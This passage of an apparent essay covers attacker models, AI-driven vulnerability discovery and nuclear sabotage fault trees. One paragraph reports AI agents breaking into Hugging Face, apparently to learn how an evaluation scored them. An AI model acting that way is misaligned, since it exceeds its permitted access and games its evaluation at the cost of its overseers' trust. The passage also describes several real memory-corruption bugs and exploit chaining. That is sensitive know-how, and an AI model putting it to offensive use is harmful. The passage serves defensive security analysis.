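With ε at ½, the penalty must be at least as large as the gain to deter anyone, but with ε at 0.9, one ninth of the gain is enough. Aumann and Lindell's proof covers all feasible attackers, whatever they want. Psychology matters only when someone picks a value of ε and relies on it to deter attackers. A water utility that shares data with its neighbours might reasonably do so. It would be unwise to rely on embarrassment to stop an anonymous criminal abroad, who may cheat, get caught and try again.

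Even among neighbours, the penalty for getting caught may be smaller than it looks. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that in the original scheme the victim detects cheating but can't prove it to anyone else, so a company that cheats can deny it and has less reputation at stake. Later schemes produce evidence that outsiders can check.

*Rational Protocol Design* (Garay, Katz and colleagues, 2013) includes the attacker's incentives in its definition of security. It describes a game in which a designer publishes a protocol and an attacker then chooses the best attack on it. The attacker gains by learning secrets or falsifying results but pays for each participant it corrupts, and the protocol is secure if no attack makes a profit. In an invented example, a group's secret is worth $10,000 to an attacker and each member demands a $3,000 bribe. A protocol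 that reveals nothing until four members have taken bribes is secure, because the attack would cost $12,000.

This approach can achieve guarantees that are impossible against an attacker with an unlimited budget. Garay and colleagues obtained full security without a fixed limit on how many participants the attacker could corrupt, as long as corruption was expensive enough compared with the gain. In *Byzantine Agreement with a Rational Adversary*, Groce, Katz and colleagues studied how computers can reach agreement when an attacker controls some of them. Agreement is classically impossible if the attacker controls half or more of the computers, but they found that this impossibility no longer holds when the attacker has suitable preferences.

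Designers may not need to know those preferences exactly. Only one of the main results of Garay and colleagues requires the attacker's exact payoffs, and the others need only limits on them. It is much safer to assume that no one would gain more than $10,000 from an attack than to assume exactly what a thief wants. But the limit is still an assumption about what people want, and it is wrong if the secret becomes worth $20,000 to somebody.

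### Attacks that do not pay

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that the worst-case attacker is the wrong starting point for ordinary internet users. If two billion people use the internet and there are two million criminals, a generous guess, users outnumber criminals by 1,000 to one. Most users therefore cannot have their own determined enemy who tries every possible attack. If users had to block every attack to be safe, a defence that blocked most of them would be worthless. Yet most people ignore most security advice and come to little harm.

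Herley's explanation is that criminals who want money have to make a profit on average, after counting failed attempts and the cost of finding victims. Some attacks are *scalable*, meaning their cost hardly rises with the number of victims. Bulk email fraud is an example, and Herley concludes that everybody needs protection from it. Most types of attack require work for each victim, so the attacker has to choose victims well.

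Profitable victims are hard to identify. If one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and a criminal needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the criminal must find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, Herley cites figures in which a positive mammogram, after decades of medical research, is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. For attacks such as spying on someone's screen from nearby, he guesses that one target in 100,000 might be profitable, so the sign would have to be 5,000 times as common.

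Dinei Florêncio and Herley give a simpler example in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Some people use their dog's name as a bank password, so an attacker who knew the name could occasionally get into an account. Learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

A thief who gets into an account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit people to receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each recruit is useful only once or twice, and Herley thinks the shortage of recruits limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

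Herley's argument is persuasive for the population he describes, but it applies poorly to a water company. He limits it to attackers who want money, and he accepts that defending against every attack may be appropriate where the stakes are very high. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that criminals who work on one victim at a time need targets whose high value is visible and rare. A utility with a public name and many customers fits that description far better than a random internet user. An extortionist also doesn't need to find an outside buyer for what he takes, because he can demand payment from its owner.

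The argument also depends on costs that can change. When Herley wrote, researching a victim took human labour. If software can do that research, attacks that were unprofitable because of the labour become attractive.

### The work-averse attacker

Allodi and colleagues turned the idea of costly attacks into a testable model. Its main assumption is that a new exploit has a large fixed cost, because someone has to engineer code that works reliably on other people's machines. Keeping an old exploit in use is cheap, because attackers can automatically disguise its code from antivirus software in minutes. An attacker with a working exploit therefore has little reason to build another until the old one stops making money.

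Attackers stop earning from an exploit when owners update their software. Suppose an exploit gives an attacker access to 100,000 machines. A second exploit, for another flaw in the same version of the same program, would add nothing because it would work on the same machines. But once owners have updated 90,000 of them, an exploit for the newer version would restore access to those machines and might repay its cost.

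The model gives the best time to introduce the new exploit:

**waiting time = (1/δ) × log[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]**

Here *C* is the cost of the exploit, *r* the revenue from each machine and *M* the number of additional machines the exploit opens. The patching rate is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers income now to income later. *C/r* is roughly the number of machines needed to recover the exploit's cost. The attacker waits longer to deploy an exploit when *C/r* is higher and less time when *M* is higher. If *C/r* falls to zero, the attacker may deploy any exploit at any time, however little it adds. Allodi and colleagues identify this case with the all-powerful attacker of the Dolev and Yao tradition, which makes that attacker a special case of the work-averse attacker.

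The model predicts that attackers who target computers in bulk will use only one vulnerability in each version of a program, choose mostly vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones.

To test these predictions, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec records that they collected in 2013, which followed individual computers for up to three years. They matched the *attack signatures*, the patterns security software uses to recognise particular attacks, to known vulnerabilities. They discarded 112 of the 1,573 signatures because each matched more than one vulnerability. They then paired successive attacks on the same computer and recorded the delay between them, which gave about 2.3 million observations.

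If attackers use one vulnerability per version, most second attacks should exploit the same vulnerability as the first. Some should exploit a new vulnerability in a different version, and hardly any should exploit a new vulnerability in the same version. Repeats were indeed the most common outcome for all four kinds of software in the data. The rest of the evidence was less tidy:

| Software | How second attacks on a new vulnerability compared with the prediction |
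|---|---|
| Plug-ins | Different version more common than same version, as predicted |
| Productivity software | No such attacks, so no real test |
| Servers | Too close to call |
| Internet Explorer | Same version more common, against the prediction |

One pair of vulnerabilities caused the result for Internet Explorer. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the second took almost no effort to write. Without that pair, the results followed the predicted order. The explanation fits the model well, although Allodi and colleagues arrived at it only after seeing the exception.

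The evidence that attackers are slow to switch exploits is stronger. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. It took around 800 days before a computer was more likely to receive an attack on a new vulnerability than on the old one.

The test of whether attackers prefer easy vulnerabilities was indirect. In the model, a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to repay its cost, and new exploits for easy vulnerabilities did reach fewer machines. But the records include only attacks that happened, so they can't be used to measure directly how often attackers looked at a difficult vulnerability and gave up. The statistical model also explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. The results support the direction of the predictions, but the model would forecast particular attacks poorly.

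Allodi and colleagues consider other explanations for the pattern. Perhaps only a few people can write exploits and they have no time to write more, or attackers struggle to find suppliers for the parts of an attack. The researchers doubt the first explanation because many sellers compete in underground markets. The data are old and come from one company's customers. They include only attacks its products recognised, so a new exploit that escaped detection would be missing. AI that writes exploits cheaply would lower *C*, and attackers who used it would behave more like the all-powerful attacker that the model was meant to replace.

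This model is attractive for the proposed design because it does not depend on attackers' origin or motive. The revenue, *r*, could be money or admiration on a hacker forum, but its size still depends on how much attackers want it. A government that badly wanted access to a few machines would have a very high *r* and little reason to wait.

Allodi and colleagues therefore limit their claims to mass attackers and exclude groups that pursue a few valuable targets. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, excludes these groups because nobody can predict their motives and targets in advance and because there are hardly any data to check a model against. The cost model can help the water utility assess threats to its billing computers, but it is very little help in assessing a deliberate attempt to poison the supply.

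Its advice for the billing computers is to find out which flaw in a program mass attackers are using and block that one, since they will mostly leave the program's other flaws alone. That could save a great deal of patching. But the utility would need an attack record to identify the flaw, because the model predicts only that there will be one. The advice also works best while few others follow it. If everyone blocked the same flaw, attackers would stop making money from the old exploit and would have a reason to build another.

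### When the description is wrong

A capability bound has a clear advantage when the attacker is one nobody had imagined. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to want to learn how an evaluation scored them. A model of motives built around thieves and saboteurs would not have included that aim, but a search for every way into the platform does not depend on knowing what the attacker wants.

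However, capability bounds overstate the danger, often by a lot. Allodi and colleagues cite research in which attacks on web users involved about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases. A searcher's report of all 50,000 could be entirely accurate and still give the defender little idea where to begin.

Experience does not easily correct the overstatement. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, observes that one successful attack shows a system to be insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. An attack can therefore refute the claim that a defence is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that it is necessary. If a utility ignores a warning for ten years and nothing happens, the person who gave the warning can still reply that the attacker has not come yet. New evidence can add defences to a list of necessary ones, but there is no comparable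 way to remove them.

Two standard pieces of advice are to choose strong random passwords and never to reuse one. According to Herley's lecture *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a person following this advice for 100 accounts, with passwords of moderate strength, would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,361 digits of pi.

Cost and motive models are easier to refute because they predict that certain attacks will be rare. If Allodi and colleagues had found that attackers exploited five flaws in every version of a program, that would have been evidence against their model. When such a model is wrong about mass attacks on ordinary computers, a defender can tolerate the damage and learn from the error. When it is wrong about a rare and catastrophic attack, the defender may not find out until the catastrophe happens. This is a strong reason for the utility to rely on capability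 bounds for its dosing equipment, even if it uses a cost or motive model for its billing system.

Capability bounds can also contain hidden guesses about motives. Suppose the managers tell the searcher that an attacker cannot enter the control room. If they mean that the door is steel and a guard stands beside it, they are describing the system, and the searcher can look for ways past both. But they may mean that nobody has ever bothered to try, which describes past attackers' wishes and fails the change-of-attacker test. Limits on money and skill have the same problem, because people who want something badly enough can hire experts or bribe staff.

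The utility could run the search several times instead of choosing a single limit. In the first run, the attacker might have only a laptop and the public website. Later runs might add a stolen password, then a job at the plant, and finally the complete access that Idaho National Laboratory's CCE method assumes. The utility would label each attack it finds with the weakest attacker who could carry it out. That label depends on how the plant is built and run, not on who the attackers are.

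## Searching software for weaknesses without modelling people

A search program can try millions of inputs on a piece of software, and nearly all of them do no harm. The search program needs an automatic check, which testers call an *oracle*, to pick out the few that do. If it doesn't model minds, that check can't depend on what an attacker wants. This condition is easiest to meet in software, because a computer can attack a copy of a program and record exactly what happens.

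### Recognising a weakness automatically

A crash is the crudest oracle, but many dangerous errors don't cause one, so testers add a memory-error detector. Programs in languages such as C can read or write beyond the memory they have reserved, and attackers can sometimes use this to take control of the machine. The widely used detector AddressSanitizer puts forbidden zones around items in memory and stops the program if the program touches one. Testers often combine it with *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs.

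*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a program that processes video. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a few slices per frame, so no slice gets that number, but an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which does. When FFmpeg decodes that slice, it treats a nonexistent block as a neighbour and writes outside its memory. A tool that detects such writes reports the error no matter who made the video or why.

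Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed this flaw for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. A memory-error detector very reliably shows that an error is real, but not whether it is important. For example, all 112 bugs that an earlier Claude model reported in the web browser Firefox were genuine.

A second oracle compares two programs that should do the same job. If they give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong. Researchers tested the compiler CompCert this way, by giving the same random programs to several compilers and comparing the results. Comparison can catch errors that never cause a crash. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. A library with that flaw accepts the forgery and keeps running normally,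 but a second library would probably reject it. The method fails if both programs contain the same mistake, and it doesn't show which of two conflicting answers is correct.

The third oracle is a formal property, a statement precise enough for a computer to check. A water utility might write that no request without a valid login ever returns a customer's record. A solver then translates the program into logical formulas and looks for an input that makes the statement false. Any input it finds is easy to verify by running the program, but somebody has to write the property first.

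The most direct oracle is a working exploit in a test environment. Carlini and colleagues give an example from the operating system FreeBSD, where a server copied data from the network into a space with room for 96 bytes. Its only length check allowed 400 bytes, so an attacker could write 304 bytes too many. The compiler had left out a standard defence, a marker value that reveals when data has spilled over, because it added one only to functions that handled a certain type of data. Someone reading the code might have expected the marker to stop the attack. The researchers discovered that it was missing only because the model built a working exploit.

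*FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) automated this kind of test for 603 known vulnerabilities. For each one, AI agents built a small web application around the vulnerable software and then attacked it. A separate language model graded the attack on a four-level scale, from no evidence to full compromise. It based the grade on the attack tools' output, the application's source code and the server's state, and ignored the attacking agent's own account of its success. The agents triggered 409 of the vulnerabilities (68%), at a cost of $1.50 per vulnerability attempted.

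This oracle is weaker than a memory-error detector because its grader is a language model. Shaikh's agents also built the applications to be attackable, for instance by letting error messages reach the attacker. A success therefore shows that an attacker can exploit the flaw under favourable conditions, which may not exist on a particular company's server.

All four oracles pass the change-of-attacker test. For example, FFmpeg writes outside its memory no matter who sent the video or why.

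### What automated searches find now

The most controlled evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in real open-source software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competitors had found only 37%. The finalists also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

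Seven systems together made the 54 discoveries. Zhang, Park and colleagues analysed the final in *SoK* (2026), which shares its title with the survey of software guarantees mentioned earlier. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 vulnerabilities in ideal conditions, and it found 34. Many of the vulnerabilities were deliberately easy, because the organisers wanted to test repairs as well as discovery. The finalists found 22 of the 29 that the fuzzer missed, which Zhang and colleagues attribute largely to language models.

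After the contest, the finalists looked for vulnerabilities in important open-source software, and had found 83 more by March 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Technology companies' own programmes are now far larger. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities, had found several in real software by summer 2025, according to the news site Techzine. A year later, Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reported 1,072 security fixes in two releases of the Chrome browser, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. Google does not say how many of those bugs AI found, but SecurityWeek reports that the company attributed the year's surge to AI. Google also runs Big Sleep and a repair agent on new Chrome code every day. In May 2026, this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

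By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real. The rate may differ for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look most severe.

OpenAI concentrated on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs a large share of the world's servers. It looked for flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run, the company's system confirmed 948 of these flaws and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the unreleased model built a working exploit for each one, at about $1,280 per flaw.

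These results are encouraging for the second step of the proposed design. Carlini and colleagues essentially asked their model to find a vulnerability in a program, without mentioning who might attack or why. The results also make the later steps harder, since Anthropic knew of patches for only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to the software's maintainers.

### Choosing where to look first

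Even a cheap search requires a choice of where to start, and knowledge of attackers could inform that choice. Carlini and colleagues first had the model rate every file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined constants got a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet or checked users' identities might get a 5. Agents then searched the files from the highest rating to the lowest.

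The rating depends on what the code does and how easily an outsider can reach it, so it appears to pass the change-of-attacker test. However, the model learned from human writing that includes many accounts of real attacks, so its ratings may draw on something like an attack record that nobody can inspect. Researchers could look for this by comparing the ratings with a simple mechanical rule, such as ranking files by how few steps separate them from data that an outsider controls.

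Several DARPA finalists combined language models with program-analysis tools and lists of functions that often lead to vulnerabilities. Two teams ranked suspicious code by adding up weighted votes from different tools. Google gives its models a record of every vulnerability found in Chrome, along with the full history of changes to the code. This is a record of bugs, and most bugs never become attacks, but it isn't entirely independent of attackers because people look hardest for bugs where they expect attacks.

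In 2025, knowledge of attackers helped Google's AI agent Big Sleep find a flaw in the database software SQLite. Google's threat intelligence team had seen signs that someone was preparing to exploit a flaw there, but could not identify it. According to Techzine, Google believes this was the first time an AI agent directly prevented an exploit. A searcher that does not model people might have found the same flaw eventually, but it would have had no reason to search SQLite at that time.

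OpenAI's commercial bug finder starts with a *threat model*, a description of how someone could attack the system. The first version, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, read the whole project to write one. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the later version's threat model can cover what the system does, what it trusts and where it is most exposed. The tool uses the threat model to rank findings by expected impact. Over 30 days, it scanned 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings.

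Users can edit the threat model, and the tool revises it when they change the importance of a finding. A water utility could add its asset values to the threat model, but if an unstated fear of thieves had influenced those values, it would also affect the tool's rankings.

### Why no search covers everything

In the proposed design, the AI must find every way to harm an asset, but there are too many possibilities to try them all. A single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. An ordinary program stores millions of numbers, and its behavior can also depend on the order in which events happen.

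Searchers therefore cover only a sample of the possible weaknesses, and different searchers find different ones. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the security company Echo, in which three leading models searched the same three open-source projects with the same tools. Of the 121 distinct issues left after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, only one had been found by all three models, 20 by two, and 100 by just one.

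Ecologists have a method for estimating how much such a search has missed. If they see many species only once and few species twice, they infer that many more remain unseen. Anne Chao's estimator gives an approximate minimum:

**unseen = (searches − 1)/searches × (found once)² / (2 × found twice)**

With Echo's figures, this is ⅔ × 100² / 40, or about 167, which would mean that the three models together missed more issues than they found. The estimate is rough, and it would be too high if Echo failed to remove some false alarms, because different models are unlikely to make the same mistake. It would also be too high if the models had complementary strengths, so that an issue found by one was less likely to be found by another.

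Separate searches sometimes find the same flaw. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that a firm using one of its models found a critical flaw in the programming language PHP, and that another security company discovered it independently.

Repeating a search helps because the same model finds different bugs on different runs. Google runs its models over Chrome's code several times for this reason. Carlini and colleagues ran theirs about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

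That flaw also shows how harmless errors can combine. A computer receiving data can report which ranges of bytes have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that normally did no damage. A second error could crash the machine, but only if the start of the range was both below one number and above a higher one, which would be impossible in ordinary arithmetic. OpenBSD compared these numbers by subtraction, however, and a large enough difference wraps round from positive to negative, like a car's odometer passing its maximum. A start value about two billion away from the real data satisfied both conditions, so a remote attacker could crash the machine.

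Chaining vulnerabilities multiplies the possibilities further. Linux places its kernel at a random location in memory, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know where to write. A second vulnerability that lets the attacker read memory can reveal the location. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen Linux exploits in which the model chained two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities. If a network has 1,000 weaknesses, there are about 994 billion ways to put four of them in order. Most of these can be ruled out because each step must provide something the next one needs, but only once the searcher knows what every weakness provides. A list of findings that omits apparently minor weaknesses may therefore omit the first step of a serious attack.

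Formal verification avoids this problem by reasoning about all inputs at once. In the FreeBSD example, a proof of safety would have to show that the copied data never exceeds 96 bytes. The program only limits the length to 400, so the proof fails, and a length of 97 is a counterexample. If the check had limited the length to 96, one short argument would have covered every possible message. Proofs about loops similarly show that a condition holds at the start and that each pass preserves it, so the number of passes doesn't matter.

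No general procedure can do this for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a program will finish, and a similar limit applies to most other questions about what programs do. Verification tools therefore need help from people, examine only inputs up to a fixed size, or sometimes fail to reach an answer.

A completed proof covers only the property it states, and a hardware flaw can undo it, as Spectre did for seL4. Memory-safe programming languages have similar limits. Rust, for example, automatically rules out most memory errors but lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe" when they need direct access to memory. The model that Carlini and colleagues tested found a memory error in one such section of software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate. The error let one customer's machine write to the host's memory.

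A water utility can realistically aim for proof with a small program that limits the chlorine dose, but not with its whole office network, where it has to rely on sampling. For the network, "every way to harm it" means every way found by a search of a stated size.

### Flaws that depend on what the designers meant

Suppose the utility's website shows a customer's bill at an address that ends in 1042. If the customer changes the number to 1043, the site displays a neighbour's bill. The program has done exactly what its code specifies, without crashing or making a memory error. This is a *logic flaw*, a difference between what a program does and what its designers meant it to do. If the pages had shown public water-quality reports instead of bills, the same behaviour would have been proper. The searcher can't tell the two cases apart without knowing what the pages are for.

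Carlini and colleagues report that their model can often make this distinction, recognising, for example, that a login function should admit only authorised users even if the code contains a way around it. But they have no equivalent here to the nearly perfect check that a memory-error detector provides. Designers' intentions can also conflict. The model found a place where Linux deliberately reveals a memory location, which undermines the kernel's practice of hiding such locations.

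In Echo's test, the three models disagreed about one issue in a software package with more than 350 million downloads a month. One rated it critical, another high, and the third treated it as documented behaviour rather than a vulnerability. Echo tested the issue and rated it low. Anthropic's count of confirmed vulnerabilities is similarly ambiguous, because it includes bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, arguing, for example, that the program was never meant to withstand that kind of attack.

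The safest solution for a mind-blind searcher is to have the designers write down what they meant. Google encourages Chrome's developers to add files that explain which parts of the code should trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent uses these files to check findings. The utility could similarly write down a rule that customers may see only their own bills, and the logic flaw would then violate a formal property. However, developers may leave out a rule because it seems obvious to them, and a missing rule is much harder to notice than a missing pump.

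Another solution is to infer the rule from the code. Dawson Engler and colleagues (2001) did this in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* and found hundreds of errors in operating systems such as Linux. If 40 of the utility's web pages check who owns a record before displaying it and one page doesn't, the missing check is probably a mistake. The method only counts patterns and looks for exceptions, although Engler and colleagues described it as inferring programmers' beliefs. It can't find a mistake that the programmers made consistently, so if none of the 41 pages checked ownership, there would be no exception to find.

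A language model can go further by guessing the designers' intentions from function names, comments and general knowledge of what people expect from a billing site. Those intentions stay the same when poisoners replace thieves, so the guess passes the change-of-attacker test. But it breaks the stricter rule that the AI must not model anyone's beliefs or goals. The safety arguments of Kumar and Garrabrant require the AI to be ignorant of minds, so independence from attackers' motives is not enough. Arbital's version of the rule allows an approved class of limited models, which might include a guess as simple as "bills are private". It would be harder to justify a model that worked out what a particular programmer had misunderstood.

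### Whether the searcher can be ignorant of people

Today's best bug finders are general language models trained on human writing. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model to exploit software, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic therefore can't simply extract a bug-finding component from the model. A bug finder that knows little about people would have to come from older tools, different training data or removing knowledge about people from an existing model.

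Fuzzers and solvers are certainly mind-blind. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the fuzzer found 30 of 40 planted vulnerabilities in C programs but only 4 of 23 in Java programs. Java programs often require highly structured input, which random changes seldom produce, and some of the Java vulnerabilities made programs run slowly or exhaust their memory instead of corrupting it. A utility that relies on mind-blind tools might therefore do reasonably well on its controllers, if their software is in C, and badly on a customer website in Java.

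A little help from language models can make a large difference. One DARPA finalist, BugBuster, relied mainly on fuzzing and program analysis and used language models only for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. It earned 70.1 points for finding vulnerabilities, second to the winner's 79.6, although several rivals had stopped working partway through. Google also still finds fuzzing especially effective for bugs that involve distant parts of Chrome. But these results may overstate how well fuzzing now compares with language models, because the contest took place in 2025 and the models have improved a great deal since.

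Even a model trained only on code would learn from words that people wrote for other people, such as comments, error messages and the names in the code. Developers of coding models usually add more human text. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of coding models that also learned from documentation and discussions of proposed code changes. Developers could strip all this out, but they would lose many of the clues that reveal logic flaws. No public experiment seems to show how well a large model trained on stripped code would find vulnerabilities.

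Developers could instead filter a particular subject out of ordinary training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words), and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information when a request included it.

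That result is the strongest evidence that developers can keep knowledge out of a model, but knowledge of minds would be harder to filter out. Biological weapons are a narrow subject with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas people's beliefs and aims appear in novels, news reports, legal judgments and bug reports. A thorough filter would therefore remove much of what makes general language models useful. The utility's own code and manuals would also reintroduce information about people to a filtered searcher.

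Unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge after training, has a worse record. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that further training undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. That work also concerned hazardous knowledge such as biology. The utility might not expect anyone to retrain its searcher maliciously, but developers regularly train models further to improve them, and they would have to check whether these ordinary updates also bring back suppressed knowledge.

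Much less research has been done on minds in particular. In *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identified the parameters that most affected a model's ability to work out what somebody else believes, and altered as few as 0.001% of the model's total. The model then did substantially worse both on tests of this ability and at understanding language in general. This suggests that the two abilities depend on some of the same parameters, so removing one might damage the other. The experiment did not test whether further training would restore the lost ability. There seems to be no published study that removes knowledge of minds from a bug finder and measures the effect on its searches.

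For now, a company that wants the strongest search has to use a model with knowledge of people and withhold information about attackers from it. The findings then depend less on attackers' motives, but the model can still reason about whoever reviews its work. Developers manage that risk mainly by isolating the model. Google's models examine Chrome's code on locked-down machines without general internet access, and Carlini and colleagues ran theirs in a closed environment.

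The utility could also divide the search according to its asset values. It could use fuzzers, solvers and proofs on the small amount of code that controls chlorine dosing, where people can write down exactly what the program must never do. An isolated language model could search the billing website, where the logic flaws are more varied and a missed one does less damage. The tools searching the dosing code would then be truly mind-blind, but possibly less thorough than a language model. To reduce that risk, the utility could let a language model suggest starting inputs for the fuzzer, as BugBuster did, and accept a finding only when a mechanical oracle confirms it.

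## Searching physical systems for ways to cause harm

A searcher can attack a copy of a program to see what breaks, but nobody can do that to a working power station, so a search for physical attacks has to use a model, such as a diagram of which parts depend on which or equations for the flow of electricity. Engineers have run searches like this since the 1970s, and their methods closely resemble the proposed design. People name the harm, and a computer finds the combinations of damage that would cause it. These methods use knowledge of attackers mainly to limit what they assume attackers can do.

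### From a radiation release to a list of rooms

US nuclear plants must give extra protection to their *vital areas*, which contain the equipment that keeps a saboteur from causing a dangerous release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, at first wanted nearly all safety equipment treated as vital. In *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (2008), Varnado and Whitehead of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, describe how to find a smaller set of areas whose protection is still enough to prevent sabotage.

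Their method relies on a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with an unacceptable event and works backwards through its causes. It joins causes with "or" where any one of them is enough, and with "and" where the event needs all of them. Suppose an invented cooling system has one water tank, two pumps, and power from both the mains and a generator. Either pump is enough, and so is either source of power:

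**cooling fails = tank fails OR (pump A AND pump B fail) OR (mains AND generator fail)**

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that causes the event and includes nothing unnecessary. This system has three: the tank alone, the two pumps, and the two power sources. Disabling the tank and a pump would also cause the event, but that combination isn't minimal because disabling the tank is enough. An attacker who can disable only one component has one option, and an attacker who can disable two has three.

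The same tree shows what to defend. An attack fails if the defender protects at least one component in every cut set, so the plant could protect the tank, one of the two pumps and one of the two power sources. That gives four possible sets of three components, and the plant can choose the cheapest to protect.

For a real plant, Varnado and Whitehead set out nine steps:

1. List the radioactive material on the site, mainly the reactor core and the spent fuel.
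2. Decide whether someone could scatter any of it directly, for example with explosives.
3. List the events that could cause a release indirectly, such as a broken cooling pipe, and the safety systems that would contain each one.
4. Combine all of these in a fault tree.
5. Remove any act that is beyond the abilities of the attacker the government has told plants to prepare for.
6. Replace each remaining act with the places where someone could carry it out.
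7. Solve the tree for its minimal cut sets, which are now combinations of places that an attacker would have to reach.
8. Find the combinations of places whose protection would block all of those attacks.
9. Choose one of these combinations to protect, considering cost, safety and the reliability of the equipment.

Much of the tree comes from the plant's existing accident analysis. In one example, a reactor with a pipe break more than eight inches wide needs one of two low-pressure pumps and two of three accumulators, which are tanks that inject water. A saboteur who caused such a break would also have to disable both pumps or any two accumulators. The analysts keep this logic but discard the accident probabilities, because a saboteur can cause failures that almost never happen by chance. They also add acts that the accident analysis left out, such as breaching a thick pipe.

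The sixth step can change the results greatly. If both pumps in the invented system are in one room, an intruder who gets in can disable both. Varnado and Whitehead also tell analysts to assume that the plant loses mains power during an attack, since guards at the plant can't protect distant power lines. Losing the generator would then be enough to stop the cooling. An attacker who could get into only one place could therefore stop it by reaching the tank, the pump room or the generator. Analysts also have to consider whether fire, smoke or flooding could spread between rooms.

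The attacker does not affect the fault tree until the fifth step. Varnado and Whitehead point out that the earlier work remains valid if the official description of the attacker changes, so the first four steps pass the change-of-attacker test. The analysts also do not have to guess what an intruder knows. For example, they must not leave out a cable just because an intruder might fail to recognise it. They treat rescue actions by the plant's operators as certain to succeed if the operators have enough time, safe access, training and written procedures, among other conditions, and otherwise as certain to fail. This means they do not have to predict how a frightened person would behave.

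*Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reports that analysts had applied sabotage fault trees to about 30 plants by 1980. Within a few years, they had covered every US nuclear plant. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but not that it prevented any sabotage, because there was no comparable group of plants without it.

### Reaching the target before the guards do

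Once security engineers have a list of vital areas, they use *path analysis*, which Sandia helped develop in the 1970s, to study whether an intruder could reach them. For each route to a target, they estimate the chance of detecting an intruder at every barrier, the delay each barrier causes and the time guards need to respond. An alarm is useful only if the guards can arrive before the intruder finishes.

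Suppose guards at the invented water utility need 240 seconds to reach the treatment controls, and each alarm sounds as the intruder starts on a barrier:

| Barrier | Chance of detection | Time to get past it | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 20 seconds | 290 seconds |
| Building door | 80% | 90 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Control cabinet | 90% | 180 seconds | 180 seconds |

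The alarms on the fence and the door give the guards enough time, but the one on the cabinet does not, even though it is the most reliable. If the alarms work independently, the result is:

**chance of an alarm in time = 1 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 90%**

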